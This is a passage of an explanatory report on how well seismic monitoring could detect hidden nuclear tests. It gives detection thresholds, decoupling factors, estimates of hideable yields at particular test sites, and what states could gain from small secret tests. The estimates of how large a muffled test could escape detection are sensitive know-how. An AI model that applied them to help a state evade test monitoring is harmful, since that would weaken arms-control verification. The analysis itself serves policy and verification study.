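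The uncertainty therefore mostly hurts a tester who wants to hide, because assuming too high a factor gets the tester caught but only makes a monitor more cautious. For hard rock, the seismologists advised monitors to assume a factor of up to 40, but they thought a state anxious to stay hidden would have to assume only 10 to 20 and keep its tests below 500 tons.

However, this argument only describes what a careful tester would risk, and some governments are not careful. A state with overconfident engineers might attempt a larger test and escape detection because conditions happened to be favourable. The 2002 committee also noted that experts in particular fields were confident that some of the practical problems could be solved. Uncertainty about muffling therefore makes a large hidden test less likely but doesn't rule one out.

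Muffling also works less well at high frequencies. In one calculation for a 10 kt explosion, the muffling factor fell from about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at 10 cycles per second. The low-frequency factor matters for distant stations, but nearby stations can often record waves of up to 20 cycles per second where the rock transmits them well. The models behind this result have the same weaknesses as the others, but the result still gives a tester another reason to distrust the factor of 70 wherever monitors have stations close by.

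Hiding a test among the blasts at a large mine adds little, because an unmuffled nuclear explosion would have to be less than about 10 percent as large as the mine blast, or a few tens of tons.

### The results of the calculation

The committee combined these steps in a table, whose main rows are below. Yields are in kilotons and apply to regions where seismic waves travel well. Only the 10 percent rows matter to a tester.

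| Stations and region | Chance of detection | Magnitude | No muffling | Muffled in salt (factor 70) | Muffled in hard rock (factor 20 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stations within about 1,600 km | 10% | 2.2 | 0.006 | 0.4 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Stations within about 1,600 km | 90% | 2.8 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Distant stations: Asia, Europe, North Africa, North America | 10% | 3.0 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.7–1.4 |
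| Distant stations: Asia, Europe, North Africa, North America | 90% | 3.4 | 0.09 | 6.2 | 1.7–3.6 |
| Distant stations: other regions | 10% | 3.4 | 0.09 | 6.2 | 1.8–3.6 |
| Distant stations: other regions | 90% | 3.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 4–9 |

Each row of the table starts from the magnitude. At magnitude 3.0, the formula gives a yield of 0.035 kt, which the committee rounded to 0.04. Multiplying 0.035 by 70 gives 2.5 kt for salt, and multiplying it by 20 and 40 gives 0.7 and 1.4 kt for hard rock. Every yield is higher in places where seismic waves travel poorly. The two formulas imply that it is 2.5 times higher, although a note to the table gives a factor of about four.

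The National Research Council warned against treating the table as a list of tests that states could hide in practice. The salt column is especially doubtful. Only its first entry, 0.4 kt, is close to the size of the Sterling test, and the others assume that a factor of 70 holds for explosions up to 40 times larger, which it did not at Azgir. Suitable salt is also scarce. Most of the Soviet Union's salt domes are now in Kazakhstan, and the committee expected intelligence agencies to notice a state preparing a new cavity in one of the remaining places.

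The committee concluded from these figures that a tester in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kt, even with full muffling, to keep the risk of detection to 10 percent. This conclusion depends on the nearby stations. With them, the largest hidden test is 0.4 kt in salt and 0.1 to 0.2 kt in hard rock. With distant stations alone, it is 2.5 kt in salt and as much as 1.4 kt in hard rock, so the table would not support a 1 kt limit. For the world as a whole, the committee said only that muffling was credible below "a few kilotons".

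One sentence in the chapter mislabels the worldwide figure, giving about 90 tons as the "fully decoupled" yield that a cautious tester could hide from the IMS. The table shows that 90 tons is the yield without muffling. Muffling in hard rock would raise it to between 1.8 and 3.6 kt, so anyone who relied on that sentence would underestimate the largest test that could be hidden by a factor of at least 20. In the chapter's list of what states could achieve at each yield, the last row is also mislabelled. It says below 10 kt, but it follows a row for 1 to 10 kt and must mean above 10 kt.

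### Novaya Zemlya

Monitors do much better at places they watch closely. The best public example is Russia's test site at Novaya Zemlya. Norway and the United States have monitored it together for decades, using groups of seismometers in mainland Norway, Finland and the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen. Seismologists combine the records from four of these groups, shifting them in time so that waves from the test site line up and waves from elsewhere mostly do not.

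The National Research Council put the 90 percent threshold there between magnitude 2.0 and 2.5. The range reflects changes in background noise. On 9 February 1998, for example, the combined stations could have detected an event of about magnitude 1.8 for most of the day. Waves from an earthquake in the distant Sea of Okhotsk then raised the threshold to 3.1 for about ten minutes. A tester could hardly time a test for such a moment, since nobody can predict earthquakes.

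For the main test site, the constant in the formula is 4.3, between the two values used elsewhere. With this constant, magnitudes of 2.0 and 2.5 convert to about 5 and 15 tons. To have a 90 percent chance of escaping detection, a tester would have to reduce these yields by a factor of three, to between 2 and 5 tons. The site has no thick salt, so a tester could muffle the explosion only in hard rock, which would reduce the signal by a factor of 20 to 40. The largest test that could be hidden there is therefore at most 5 tons times 40, or 200 tons.

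That maximum is approximate. The seismologists advising the committee used a reduction of 2.5 instead of three and arrived at 250 tons, and they also mention an upper figure of 420 tons. All of these figures are below half a kiloton. Radioactive gas could also reveal a secret test at the site. Many of the Soviet tests there leaked it, and instruments can now detect much smaller traces.

At Lop Nor, China's test site, the published detection threshold was magnitude 2.8, which corresponds to about 20 tons without muffling. With muffling in hard rock, the yield rises to 400 to 900 tons at the 90 percent level. Dividing that range by three to allow for a cautious tester gives roughly 130 to 300 tons. The threshold came from studies that were more than ten years old in 2012, and the seismologists thought monitoring had probably improved since.

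### Why the ceiling fell after 2002

The 2002 National Academy of Sciences committee reached its limit of 1 or 2 kt by judgement rather than directly from a formula. It found that the IMS would detect unmuffled tests down to 100 tons or less throughout the main areas of Europe, Asia and Africa, and down to 30 to 60 tons across most of Eurasia and northern Africa. Multiplying 100 tons by the Sterling factor of 70 gives 7 kt, which the committee considered an upper limit.

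The committee rejected 7 kt because a tester would have to overcome many obstacles at once. The cavity would have to work as planned at a yield far above Sterling's, the device would have to explode with no more force than expected, all radioactive gas would have to stay contained, and everyone involved would have to keep the secret. The tester might then have to repeat all this several times. The committee admitted that experts had found it hard to agree on a single maximum. It more firmly rejected claims that muffling could hide 20 or 50 kt. Even if muffling weakened the signal by a factor of 70, these explosions would look like ones of about 290 and 710 tons, far above the detection threshold.

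By 2012 the calculation gave less than 1 kt for most of the northern continents. Better instruments do not seem to explain the whole change, because putting the 2012 figures through the earlier calculation, 90 tons times 70, gives 6.2 kt, close to the earlier 7 kt. The National Research Council described the main IMS network as performing much as the 2002 study had predicted. That was still an achievement, because only three IMS stations of any kind had been certified in October 2000, compared with 264 by February 2011.

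Using the 10 percent level instead of the 90 percent level reduces the 6.2 kt figure to 2.5 kt, and also assuming hard rock instead of salt reduces it to between 0.7 and 1.4 kt. Neither change requires better seismometers, and the 2002 committee had probably allowed for much of their effect informally when it settled on 1 or 2 kt.

The remaining reduction, to between 0.1 and 0.2 kt in hard rock, comes from using stations within about 1,600 km of the test, and reflects a real improvement in monitoring. Waves that travel this far through the Earth's crust carry more information than those that reach distant stations, but they are harder to interpret because the crust varies from place to place. Researchers had known for years that these waves were useful, and the recordings from Central Asia had confirmed it by revealing 26 missed Soviet explosions. In the decade after 2002, seismologists mapped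 how the waves behave across whole continents and made the methods part of routine monitoring. Available seismic data grew about tenfold, partly because countries that had been closed to American researchers began to share it. In many continental areas, nearby stations made monitoring up to ten times more sensitive than it was with distant stations alone.

The lower ceiling therefore depends on stations that the treaty organisation does not control. Many of them belong to national earthquake networks or research groups. The 2002 committee warned that such stations are not always reliable and that their data may take days to arrive. The open station closest to Lop Nor is in China, and its recordings reached the public archive about a month late. A government planning a test could presumably withhold data from stations on its own territory. But a sudden gap might arouse suspicion, and stations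 in neighbouring countries would keep recording.

### Figures since 2012

More recent statements from the treaty organisation give a higher figure. In February, Floyd (2026) said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the IMS could detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more and had detected all six North Korean tests. Later that month, asked about two very small seismic events in western China in 2020, Floyd (2026) said the system could identify events "consistent with nuclear test explosions" from 500 tonnes upwards. In April, the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw quoted him as being "way less confident" about anything smaller. Floyd (2026) repeated the 500-tonne figure in an August article.

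This does not necessarily mean that monitoring has become worse. The 2012 study gave 0.56 kt for an unmuffled test in the least favourable conditions, where the network is weakest and the rock carries waves poorly. A figure of 500 tonnes is close to that and would make sense as a level the organisation is willing to promise worldwide. Identifying an explosion can also take a stronger signal than detecting one. The IMS recorded both of the 2020 events, for example, although they were far below 500 tonnes.

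The figure does affect how much a state might hide in a poorly monitored place. A tester who reduced 500 tonnes by a factor of three and then muffled the explosion in hard rock could in theory reach about 3 to 7 kt. That is somewhat more than the "few kilotons" the 2012 committee allowed for the world as a whole, and many times the roughly 200 tons it allowed at Novaya Zemlya. The largest test a state could hide therefore depends heavily on where it can test, and the states with the most testing experience have sites that monitors have studied for decades.

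## Working out what hidden nuclear tests would gain

A state that can hide a test of a few hundred tons still needs a reason to carry one out. Both Academy committees set out the possible reasons in a table that lists, for each range of yield, the chance of hiding a test and what a state could achieve with it. They assessed experienced and inexperienced states separately. The National Academy of Sciences defines an inexperienced state as one that lacks the right combination of test data, advanced instruments and analytical methods, and has not received the missing knowledge from anyone else.

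The table below merges the two versions, using the 2012 ranges and noting where the 2002 committee differed. In it, a safety test checks that a weapon would release almost no nuclear energy if its chemical explosive went off by accident at a single point. A proof test tries out a finished design at its full yield. Design codes are computer programs that predict how a weapon will behave.

| Yield | Chance of hiding it | What an inexperienced state could achieve | What an experienced state could achieve in addition |
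|---|---|---|---|
| None (legal) | Nothing to hide | Simple, heavy fission weapons | Limited insight into boosted weapons |
| Below 1 ton | Likely to escape detection | Practice with weapons physics; safety tests, with difficulty (2002 only) | Safety tests; confidence in some very small fission weapons; answers to some questions about existing weapons and design codes (2012 only) |
| 1 to 100 tons | May escape detection, depending on the place (2002: likely to, up to 10 tons) | Safety tests; limited improvements to simple fission weapons | Weapons with yields well below 1 kt |
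| 100 tons to 1 kt (2002: up to 1 or 2 kt) | Poor without muffling, better with it | Improved fission weapons; confidence in some small designs | Proof tests of compact weapons of about 1 kt; checks on existing weapons and design codes (2012 only); partial development of primaries (2002 only) |
| 1 to 10 kt (2002: up to 20 kt) | Unlikely to escape detection | First work on boosted weapons; eventually some small thermonuclear ones | Full development of small boosted and thermonuclear weapons |
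| Above 10 kt (2002: above 20 kt) | None | Eventually, boosted and thermonuclear weapons of full size | New kinds of boosted and thermonuclear weapons |

The entries describe what a state could do, which may be more than it would choose to do. The National Research Council also warned that any such table risks oversimplifying, and that its column on detection does not describe any particular network or place. At Novaya Zemlya, for example, a 1 kt test muffled in hard rock would produce a signal like that of a 25 to 50 ton explosion. Monitors can detect explosions there as small as 5 to 15 tons nine times out of ten, so such a test would be harder to hide than the table indicates.

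The 2002 committee thought tests of up to 10 tons would probably escape detection, while the 2012 committee thought this only of tests below one ton. The second committee was slightly more generous, however, about what experienced states could learn from small explosions. Its table adds work on existing weapons and design codes to what these states could achieve, even below one ton. The table has no separate entry for the partial development of primaries, but it lists confirming some untested designs as possible with explosions of less than 1 kt.

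### Who can hide tests and who needs them

The states best able to hide tests have the least to gain from them. Russia and China know how to contain an underground explosion, but they already have many kinds of tested weapons, and small tests would add little to the harm they can do. A state new to nuclear weapons would benefit much more from better ones, but it would find small tests harder to hide and would learn less from each one.

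The National Academy of Sciences gave practical reasons why a newcomer would struggle to gain from hidden tests. Building a cavity that muffles an explosion without leaking radioactivity takes testing experience, and producing a low yield on purpose takes design experience. A newcomer that plans a 100-ton test cannot be sure the device won't release far more, and a large overshoot would reveal the test. It could work up to the planned yield through a series of smaller explosions, but each one would use scarce plutonium or uranium and give monitors another chance to detect it. Even if every test stayed hidden, the newcomer would lack the expertise to learn much from the results.

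Experienced states can learn from small tests. According to the table, they could learn more than inexperienced states in every yield range that a state might hide. But the committees found that this knowledge would hardly change the threat Russia or China poses to the United States, because their existing arsenals are already so dangerous. A neighbour of Russia with no nuclear weapons might reasonably judge the same tests differently.

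According to the study, a series of tests at 1 or 2 kt might let an inexperienced country develop, with difficulty, a fission weapon of 10 to 20 kt somewhat lighter than one it could build without testing. Some summaries have oversimplified this. The Arms Control Association, for example, reported in 2002 that such countries could not advance their know-how with tests below the detection threshold. The committee thought a lighter weapon would have some direct effect on American security, since it would fit on more missiles and military aircraft and could complicate a war like the 1991 Gulf War. It relied on detection to prevent this, because repeated tests at 1 or 2 kt would run a considerable risk of exposure, and for some states exposure would be nearly certain. A cautious newcomer would probably stay at 100 tons or less, where the gains are much smaller.

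States that have tested least also have the most to learn from open testing. The 2002 committee expected India and Pakistan to improve their weapons far more, in relative terms, than Russia or China would with the same number of tests. When President Trump raised the possibility of new tests, American experts expected other nations to follow and get a chance to catch up (Losey 2025, *Experts*).

The 2012 table does not account for outside help. Its title limits it to a world in which weapons knowledge does not spread from state to state. The 2002 committee noted that experienced advisers could reduce the number of tests a newcomer needed and improve its chances of hiding them. A newcomer with such advisers would have the most to gain and some of the skill needed to hide its tests, a combination that neither column of the table describes.

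### Why new strategic weapons need larger tests

The firmest claim in the two studies is about strategic weapons, the long-range, mostly thermonuclear arms that one major power aims at another. The National Research Council found that Russia and China were unlikely to be able to deploy new types of strategic weapons outside the range of designs they had already tested without several tests of more than a kiloton or two, and that other states could not have confidence in a modern thermonuclear weapon without tests of that size. The council expected a completed IMS and a properly funded American system to detect such tests, even if the tester tried to muffle them.

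The primary has to release enough energy to set off the second stage. Designers can learn something about a new primary from a test of 1 or 2 kt, but such a test does not show that the primary works at full yield. According to the National Academy of Sciences, a state that already had reliable primaries would gain no new capability by deploying one it had only partly tested, and it would lose confidence in its stockpile. A state with no tested primary could not rely on a partial test at all. To test a new primary with even an existing second stage, Russia would need yields well above anything it could hide. The Academy's committee also believed that an inexperienced state would have to test boosted weapons repeatedly at well above a kiloton.

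One successful hidden test is rarely enough to develop a new weapon. The National Research Council mentions advanced designs that American laboratories studied while testing was legal but never made into weapons, because the military had not established a need for them. Turning any of them into a weapon would have taken several tests of more than a kiloton.

A state can develop new weapons under a test ban, but they have to stay close to old ones that worked. This is what the 2012 committee meant by staying within the range of past experience. France planned its replacement warheads this way. A French defence paper of 2008 said that without testing, France could not guarantee exact copies of its ageing warheads. It would therefore replace them with "robust" ones, based on a concept it had validated in its last series of tests, which began in 1995.

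The gap between the yield a state can hide and the yield it needs depends on where it tests. If a state needs about 10 kt for real confidence in a thermonuclear design, as Richard Garwin suggested in 1999, it needs 50 times the 200 tons it could hide at Novaya Zemlya and at least ten times the limit for the northern continents as a whole. The gap is much smaller in the regions with the poorest monitoring, where the 2012 figures imply that a state could in theory hide about 2 to 4 kt in hard rock or 6 kt in salt. Russia and China lie outside those regions. A less experienced state might lie inside them, but it would have trouble muffling an explosion of several kilotons.

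How much a government would gain from hidden tests depends largely on how confident it needs to be that its weapons will work. The 2002 committee accepted that other countries might be less demanding than the United States. A government could deploy a weapon that would probably work, and its rivals might have to assume that it does. If the government is willing to deploy the weapon untested, hidden tests add nothing. They matter more when designers' confidence is slightly too low for deployment and a few small explosions would raise it just enough.

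Better computers might let designers learn more from a test of a given size. The 2012 committee found that an experienced state could use small hidden tests to partly check its design codes, and a code that has passed more checks is more reliable at untested yields. Designers developed much of the current American stockpile on machines that did about ten million operations a second, while an ordinary personal computer in 2000 did a billion. Neither committee estimated how much better computers could lower the test yield needed to develop a new strategic weapon, and most of the relevant data are secret.

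### Russia

Russia has several possible reasons to test. When the 2002 committee wrote, some members of the Russian weapons establishment had publicly called for thousands of new tactical, or battlefield, weapons with yields of perhaps 10 to 100 tons. The National Academy of Sciences found that Russia, if it escaped detection, could fully develop light tactical weapons of up to 1 or 2 kt. It could be reasonably confident of a 10-ton weapon after tests that released nuclear energy equal to no more than a few kilograms of TNT. Russia also rebuilt its weapons every ten years, which was expensive, and its designers would probably have preferred ones that lasted longer. Hidden tests could not have helped develop longer-lasting weapons, because testing them would likely have taken more than 10 kt.

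The two studies differ on how much testing would help Russia develop new low-yield weapons. In 2002 the committee thought that Russia could not confidently develop new weapons under a complete ban. Designers using normal methods would struggle to predict the yield of even a seemingly simple weapon of 10 to 100 tons. In 2012 the National Research Council was nearly sure that Russia could adapt its older designs into new low-yield battlefield weapons without testing. Small hidden tests could give Russia a kind of weapon it could not otherwise trust if the earlier view is right, but would add little if the later view is right. The disagreement may be about how far a weapon can depart from an old design before it counts as new, since even the 2002 committee thought Russia might get a 10-ton weapon by modifying a larger one it had already tested.

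The two committees also described the danger differently. The first said that the United States would not be affected if Russia turned, say, a 300-ton weapon into a 10-ton one. The second pointed out that tactical weapons could threaten American allies, especially those that border Russia, and said that American defence planning had to consider this. Such a weapon is easier to call insignificant if only attacks on American territory count.

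Others have taken Russian testing more seriously. The National Interest's *Is Russia Testing Nuclear Weapons Again?* quotes an American official as saying that Russia's testing activities would help to improve its nuclear weapons. It also cites a 2009 commission on American strategy, which reported that Russia was apparently conducting low-yield tests and that China possibly was too. At a U.S. House hearing in the 112th Congress (2011–2013), a member cited written testimony that Russia's modernisation included new low-yield warheads. The 2012 committee agreed that small tests might help Russia modernise and that Russia could field new low-yield weapons. But new low-yield warheads are weak evidence of secret testing if Russia could build them without testing.

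Russia or China might also test in secret just to check that their old weapons still worked. The 2002 committee did not count this as an added threat, because American planners already assume that those weapons work. It suggested that such tests might worry the United States less than if either government lost confidence in its weapons and built more to compensate.

### Tests too small for any instrument

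The smallest tests are the hardest to detect and the least useful. In a hydronuclear test, a chain reaction starts but releases less energy than the chemical explosive that set it off. The National Research Council counts these as nuclear explosions, so the treaty bans them. A tester could contain one inside a strong vessel, and distant instruments would probably record nothing. Even nearby monitors might have trouble telling it from a legal experiment with no nuclear yield. The United States carried out 27 such legal experiments between 1997 and the end of 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2013).

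American laboratories carried out 46 hydronuclear tests during a testing moratorium between 1958 and 1961, because they had found safety problems in weapons already in production and could not run full tests. The National Academy of Sciences gives the limit set for these experiments as the equivalent of four pounds of high explosive, while the National Research Council gives it as one pound. The largest nuclear release was less than a hundredth of a pound. Some people considered using such tests to develop new weapons, but the moratorium ended and the laboratories never pursued the idea. The directors of the weapons laboratories told the 2012 committee that they would rather spend the money on computer modelling and legal experiments.

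The Soviet Union relied more on hydronuclear tests. A Russian catalogue lists 85 of them at Semipalatinsk between 1958 and 1989, which Russia does not include in its total of 715 tests. Soviet physicists also used chain reactions of this kind to study how plutonium and uranium behave under extreme pressure, so the method served weapons research as well as safety work. The 2012 committee therefore thought that hydronuclear tests could still help Russia somewhat to maintain or modernise its weapons, but were unlikely to give it new strategic capabilities. The committee could not tell what China would do with them. A Chinese official had told two committee members that China did not carry out such tests.

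The same committee wrote that it could not identify any significant advantage for a state in testing below one ton. This is hard to reconcile with its finding about Russia, or with its table, which lists several gains for experienced states at that level. The statements are consistent only if a "significant" advantage means something like a new strategic weapon. Tests below one ton could then be useful to the state that conducts them without being significant to other states.

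A hydronuclear series would be expensive for a new nuclear state because it would use up plutonium or enriched uranium. The tests are mainly useful for preventing accidental explosions, which new nuclear states might not care much about at first. On-site inspections could do little about tests this small, since the National Research Council expected inspectors to have a high chance of finding evidence only above about 100 tons. The Council suggested that agreements to open test sites to outsiders could ease worries about yields of up to about one ton.

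### China

In 2002 China had about 20 intercontinental missiles at fixed sites, and a National Academy of Sciences committee could easily imagine changes that would worry the United States. China might want lighter warheads, for example, to put several on one missile. But the committee found that China could not develop a new warhead with tests of 1 or 2 kt. A larger test would be hard to hide at Lop Nor, where the signal from more than 10 kt would far exceed the detection threshold even if a cavity reduced it by a factor of 70.

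The committee also thought that China did not need new tests to become more dangerous. It could expand its forces considerably, and put several warheads on a missile, using types it had already tested. The weight of a warhead depends at least as much on its non-nuclear parts, such as power supplies and firing systems, as on its nuclear ones, and China could improve the non-nuclear parts legally. It had probably tested a warhead suitable for its new mobile missiles before it stopped testing in 1996. It lacked a reason to expand, but the committee suggested that an American missile defence system might supply one.

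China has since expanded its nuclear arsenal. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 600 warheads, with more in production. *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) cites a Swedish research institute's estimate of 620. *China’s Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Zhang draws on Chinese sources that suggest the size and shape of the force have changed with leaders' views of who China's main adversary is.

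This growth happened without an acknowledged test, which fits the committee's view that China could expand a great deal using tested designs. It does not prove that China did so, because outsiders cannot see inside the new warheads. American officials accuse China of testing in secret, using the kind of muffled explosion that an American experiment imitated this year, according to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. The growth also makes it less comforting that hidden tests would add little to the threat from China, since this is partly because China can increase that threat so much without them.

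### India and Pakistan

The difference between hidden and open testing is especially large for India and Pakistan. Both announced tests in 1998 and then declared moratoriums, and neither had signed the treaty as of 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service. With open tests, they could develop boosted and thermonuclear weapons, which would produce more destructive power from the same amount of plutonium or uranium and eventually be light enough for smaller long-range missiles. India says it has already tested a thermonuclear weapon, but the National Academy of Sciences noted substantial doubt about this and expected essentially no progress towards a stockpile of such weapons under a ban.

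The committee thought that India might be able to hide a muffled test of up to perhaps 1 kt. India is large, so leaked radioactivity would take time to drift across a border, but India could not count on escaping notice. Pakistan's chances were worse because its test sites would be closer to its borders and to foreign instruments. With hidden tests of that size, either country could check the safety of its weapons and, with difficulty, proof-test weapons of up to 1 or 2 kt, but it could not develop boosted or thermonuclear weapons.

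The committee considered this mainly from an American point of view, and neither country was a strategic adversary of the United States. It worried more that open tests might spread, since Indian tests would very probably lead Pakistan to test again and might bring China back to testing. A secret test would not prompt other countries to test unless someone discovered it. But a reliable weapon of 1 or 2 kt could matter a good deal in a war between India and Pakistan, and the table does not show this.

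### North Korea and other newcomers

North Korea had never tested a nuclear weapon when the 2002 National Academy of Sciences committee assessed it. The committee thought it would be a poor place to hide a test, because it has no suitable salt deposits and a cavity in hard rock would very likely leak radioactive material. Even a perfectly muffled 1 kt explosion would produce the seismic signal of an unmuffled one of about 15 tons, which seismic stations could readily detect in North Korea once the IMS was somewhat reinforced. With smaller tests, North Korea might progress towards a simple weapon of a few kilotons. If it gave up its treaty commitments and tested openly, it could develop a first weapon of perhaps 20 to 30 kt and, with enough plutonium, eventually a thermonuclear one.

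North Korea carried out six announced tests between 2006 and 2017 and said that the last was of a hydrogen bomb. As the committee had expected, a newcomer that wanted advanced weapons used explosions much too large to hide. This is only a weak check on the forecast about hidden tests, because North Korea wanted the world to notice, so nobody learned whether it could have hidden smaller tests or how much it would have gained from them. In September it rejected an international call to stop testing (CNA, *North Korea rejects call to halt nuclear tests*, 2026), and in November its leader, Kim Jong Un, called for more weapons (PBS News, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*, 2026).

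The North Korean tests also show that a state can become dangerous without hundreds of explosions. The National Research Council acknowledged in 2012 that India, Pakistan and perhaps North Korea had developed weapons that were "militarily significant (at least in their region)" after only a few tests. None of them had tried to hide those tests, so these cases don't contradict the claim that tests too small to detect are too small to matter.

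Iran and Iraq would have been somewhat harder to monitor than North Korea because both have salt deposits, frequent earthquakes and rock that weakens seismic waves. The 2002 committee thought that either might attempt a muffled test of up to 1 or 2 kt if it could build a suitable cavity in salt. The country could expect at most a moderately lighter and more efficient fission weapon or a successful test of a small one, but not the much larger gains that come with boosting.

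### Threats that could develop unseen

The 2012 National Research Council committee acknowledged that new threats could arise despite monitoring. A country with enough plutonium or enriched uranium could build a simple fission weapon without testing. A state or group could also obtain a tested design, as a gift or through spying, and might manage to build it without a test of its own. Inexperienced states could use small hidden tests to gain confidence, or to develop inefficient fission weapons that might threaten their region. Monitors may miss these tests, so a ban would not reliably stop them. The committee considered separately whether the United States would have to test in response.

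The calculations about long series of tests matter less to a state that wants only one. The National Research Council gave two examples: a nuclear power that needs to confirm it has fixed a fault in a warhead, and a state without nuclear experience that wants to know whether its first design works. The committee thought inexperienced states were the most likely to decide that even a single test of several kilotons was worthwhile, whether or not they tried to hide it. Seismometers would probably detect such a test, but the state would already have learned whether its design worked.

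A state could also test in the open ocean, where an explosion might be hard to trace to a government. The National Academy of Sciences pointed out that any country with a nuclear device could set it off there on a barge or small boat. Monitors would probably still detect the explosion, identify it as nuclear and locate it. A state new to nuclear weapons could use one such explosion as a proof test of a fission weapon, or even a boosted one, before deploying it. The yield could be well above 20 kt, because the tester would only need to hide its identity.

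## Comparing hidden tests with the alternatives, and the critics' case

A government might reasonably accept a ban that fails to stop some hidden tests if having no ban would be worse. The 2002 National Academy of Sciences committee thought the harm from hidden tests could only be judged against two alternatives, having no treaty and having a treaty that everyone obeys. It looked at direct effects on the testing state's weapons and at indirect effects, such as other states deciding to test or acquire nuclear weapons in response.

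### Three worlds

Without a comprehensive test ban, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty could test underground, although the United States and Russia would still be limited to 150 kt. India and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could test too. The committee thought all of these states had some reason to test. The United States might want to make its warheads safer, try new ideas or check repairs to ageing weapons. But its designs were already mature after more than 1,000 tests, so the other states would probably gain more from testing again.

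The committee worried more about the indirect effects. If testing resumed, the Non-Proliferation Treaty might break down. North Korea, Iraq and Iran might then test, and Japan, South Korea and many others might acquire nuclear weapons, some of them only for prestige. With enough tests, many of these countries could master boosted and thermonuclear weapons.

A treaty that everyone obeyed would confine advanced weapons to countries that already had them or received a precise design. It would also give monitors the right to inspect suspicious sites, but it would not stop new states from building simple fission weapons.

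In the third scenario, the treaty is in force but some states secretly test up to the 1 or 2 kt that the committee thought they could hide. The National Academy of Sciences concluded that these hidden tests would take away very little of the benefit of a treaty that everyone obeyed. It also concluded that the worst case without a treaty, in which many more adversaries had advanced weapons, was far more dangerous to the United States than the worst case of cheating under one.

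Comparing worst cases doesn't show how likely either is. The committee itself expected most states to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty even without a test ban. Thomas Scheber, a former Pentagon official, goes further in *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (Trachtenberg 2026), the proceedings of a December 2025 symposium held by the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence research group in Virginia. He rejects the idea that one or a few American tests would set off a wave of testing, because most studies of proliferation find that governments follow their own interests. But a rival's tests can affect those interests, as when Pakistan tested within weeks of India in 1998.

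The world since 2002 has matched none of the three. The treaty is not in force, yet every nuclear power except North Korea has kept to a declared halt in testing. In 2008 the Congressional Research Service noted that few people seemed to prefer this arrangement, but that the treaty's supporters accepted it as better than testing and its opponents as better than the treaty. The arrangement has lasted much longer than the committee's worst case would suggest, so the lack of a treaty does not by itself lead to widespread testing. The benefit of bringing the treaty into force may therefore be smaller than a comparison with the no-treaty world implies, unless the voluntary halt is about to end.

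### From added threat to a need to test

In 2002 the main question was how much hidden tests would add to the threat from other countries. The 2012 National Research Council committee still considered this, but it often asked instead whether the United States would have to resume testing in response. It found that hidden testing by any state was unlikely to make that necessary. The two questions can have different answers, as the table shows.

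| What another state might gain | Does it add to the threat? | Would the United States have to test in response? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia or China confirms that its old warheads work | No, since American planners already assume that they do | No, if American warheads remain reliable without tests |
| Russia develops new battlefield weapons | Yes, especially for allies on its borders | Very unlikely |
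| A new nuclear state gains confidence in a simple fission weapon | Yes, at least in its region | Very unlikely |
| A state develops a new kind of strategic weapon | Yes | Possibly, but the state would need tests too large to hide reliably |

The 2012 question is useful for deciding whether to ratify the treaty. By ratifying, the United States would give up its right to test, so it matters whether it would need to test in response to another country's cheating. If it could respond with existing weapons or conventional forces, the treaty would not prevent that response.

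But the question is a poor measure of significance. A Russian weapon can make Poland less safe even if Washington can respond without a test. Even a hostile country's first nuclear bomb would probably count as acceptable, because the United States would not need a new warhead design to deter it. Nitze's standard was stricter because it required a response that denied the violator the benefit of cheating.

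The National Research Council also pointed out that states could make some of these gains whether or not the treaty was in force. That is a good reason not to blame the treaty for those gains, but its supporters cannot claim that it prevents them either.

### New battlefield weapons

Much of the case against the treaty comes from a small group of former officials and weapon scientists. James Schlesinger, Paul Robinson and Robert Barker opposed it in 1999. All three, along with John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reviewed drafts of *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2011), a study by the National Institute for Public Policy. Scheber, who spoke at the 2025 symposium, co-directed the study. The critics' agreement is therefore not independent confirmation, and the overlap between the two Academy committees weakens their agreement in the same way. Spring (2012)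 warned in *CTBT*, a Heritage Foundation paper published a day after the second Academy study, that the Academy study had not settled the technical questions, because knowledgeable people still disagreed.

One of the critics' main arguments is that small tests can produce new weapons. Senator John Warner said in 1999 that tests too small for monitors to detect might let Russia develop "a new class of nuclear weapons". Foster later developed this argument for the Congressional Research Service. He cited Russian reports of new low-yield weapons designed to leave little radiation, and contrasted them with America's weapons, which were mostly large and dirty. He argued that in a crisis, American allies might doubt that Washington would use those large weapons to defend them, and might build their own. A congressional commission on American nuclear strategy warned in 2009 that new Russian warheads,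 together with precise delivery systems, offered new ways to threaten nuclear use in regional conflicts.

Supporters reply that the United States already has weapons of many yields. General James Cartwright, then head of US Strategic Command, said he had seen no threat that only a low-yield nuclear weapon could deter. He preferred to make conventional weapons accurate enough to replace nuclear ones. The National Research Council thought Russia could field low-yield nuclear weapons without testing, and that the United States could very probably match them without testing too.

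If so, Foster's worry about allies is mostly an argument about which weapons the United States should have. Even perfect monitoring would not remove the imbalance he describes. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official who also spoke at the symposium, believes Russia and China are testing in secret, but he would rather spend money on a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile than on American tests.

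Foster also made a claim about weapon physics that conflicts with the Academy studies. He said that tests of tons to hundreds of tons could give high confidence that a device would work when scaled up to strategic yields. The 2012 committee thought that strategic weapons outside a state's past experience would need several tests of more than a kiloton. Most of the data that would help to settle this are secret. How far allies would lose confidence in American protection is harder to settle, because it depends on their fears as well as on what the weapons can do.

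### Restraint on one side only

The critics' argument about American weapons is more important to the National Academy of Sciences' case, because secret Russian tests to keep old warheads reliable would directly threaten the United States only if America's own warheads became unreliable without tests. The Academy acknowledged that some critics expected that to happen. It answered that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing, and that if Russia or China had severe problems with theirs, the tests needed to fix them would probably be too large to hide.

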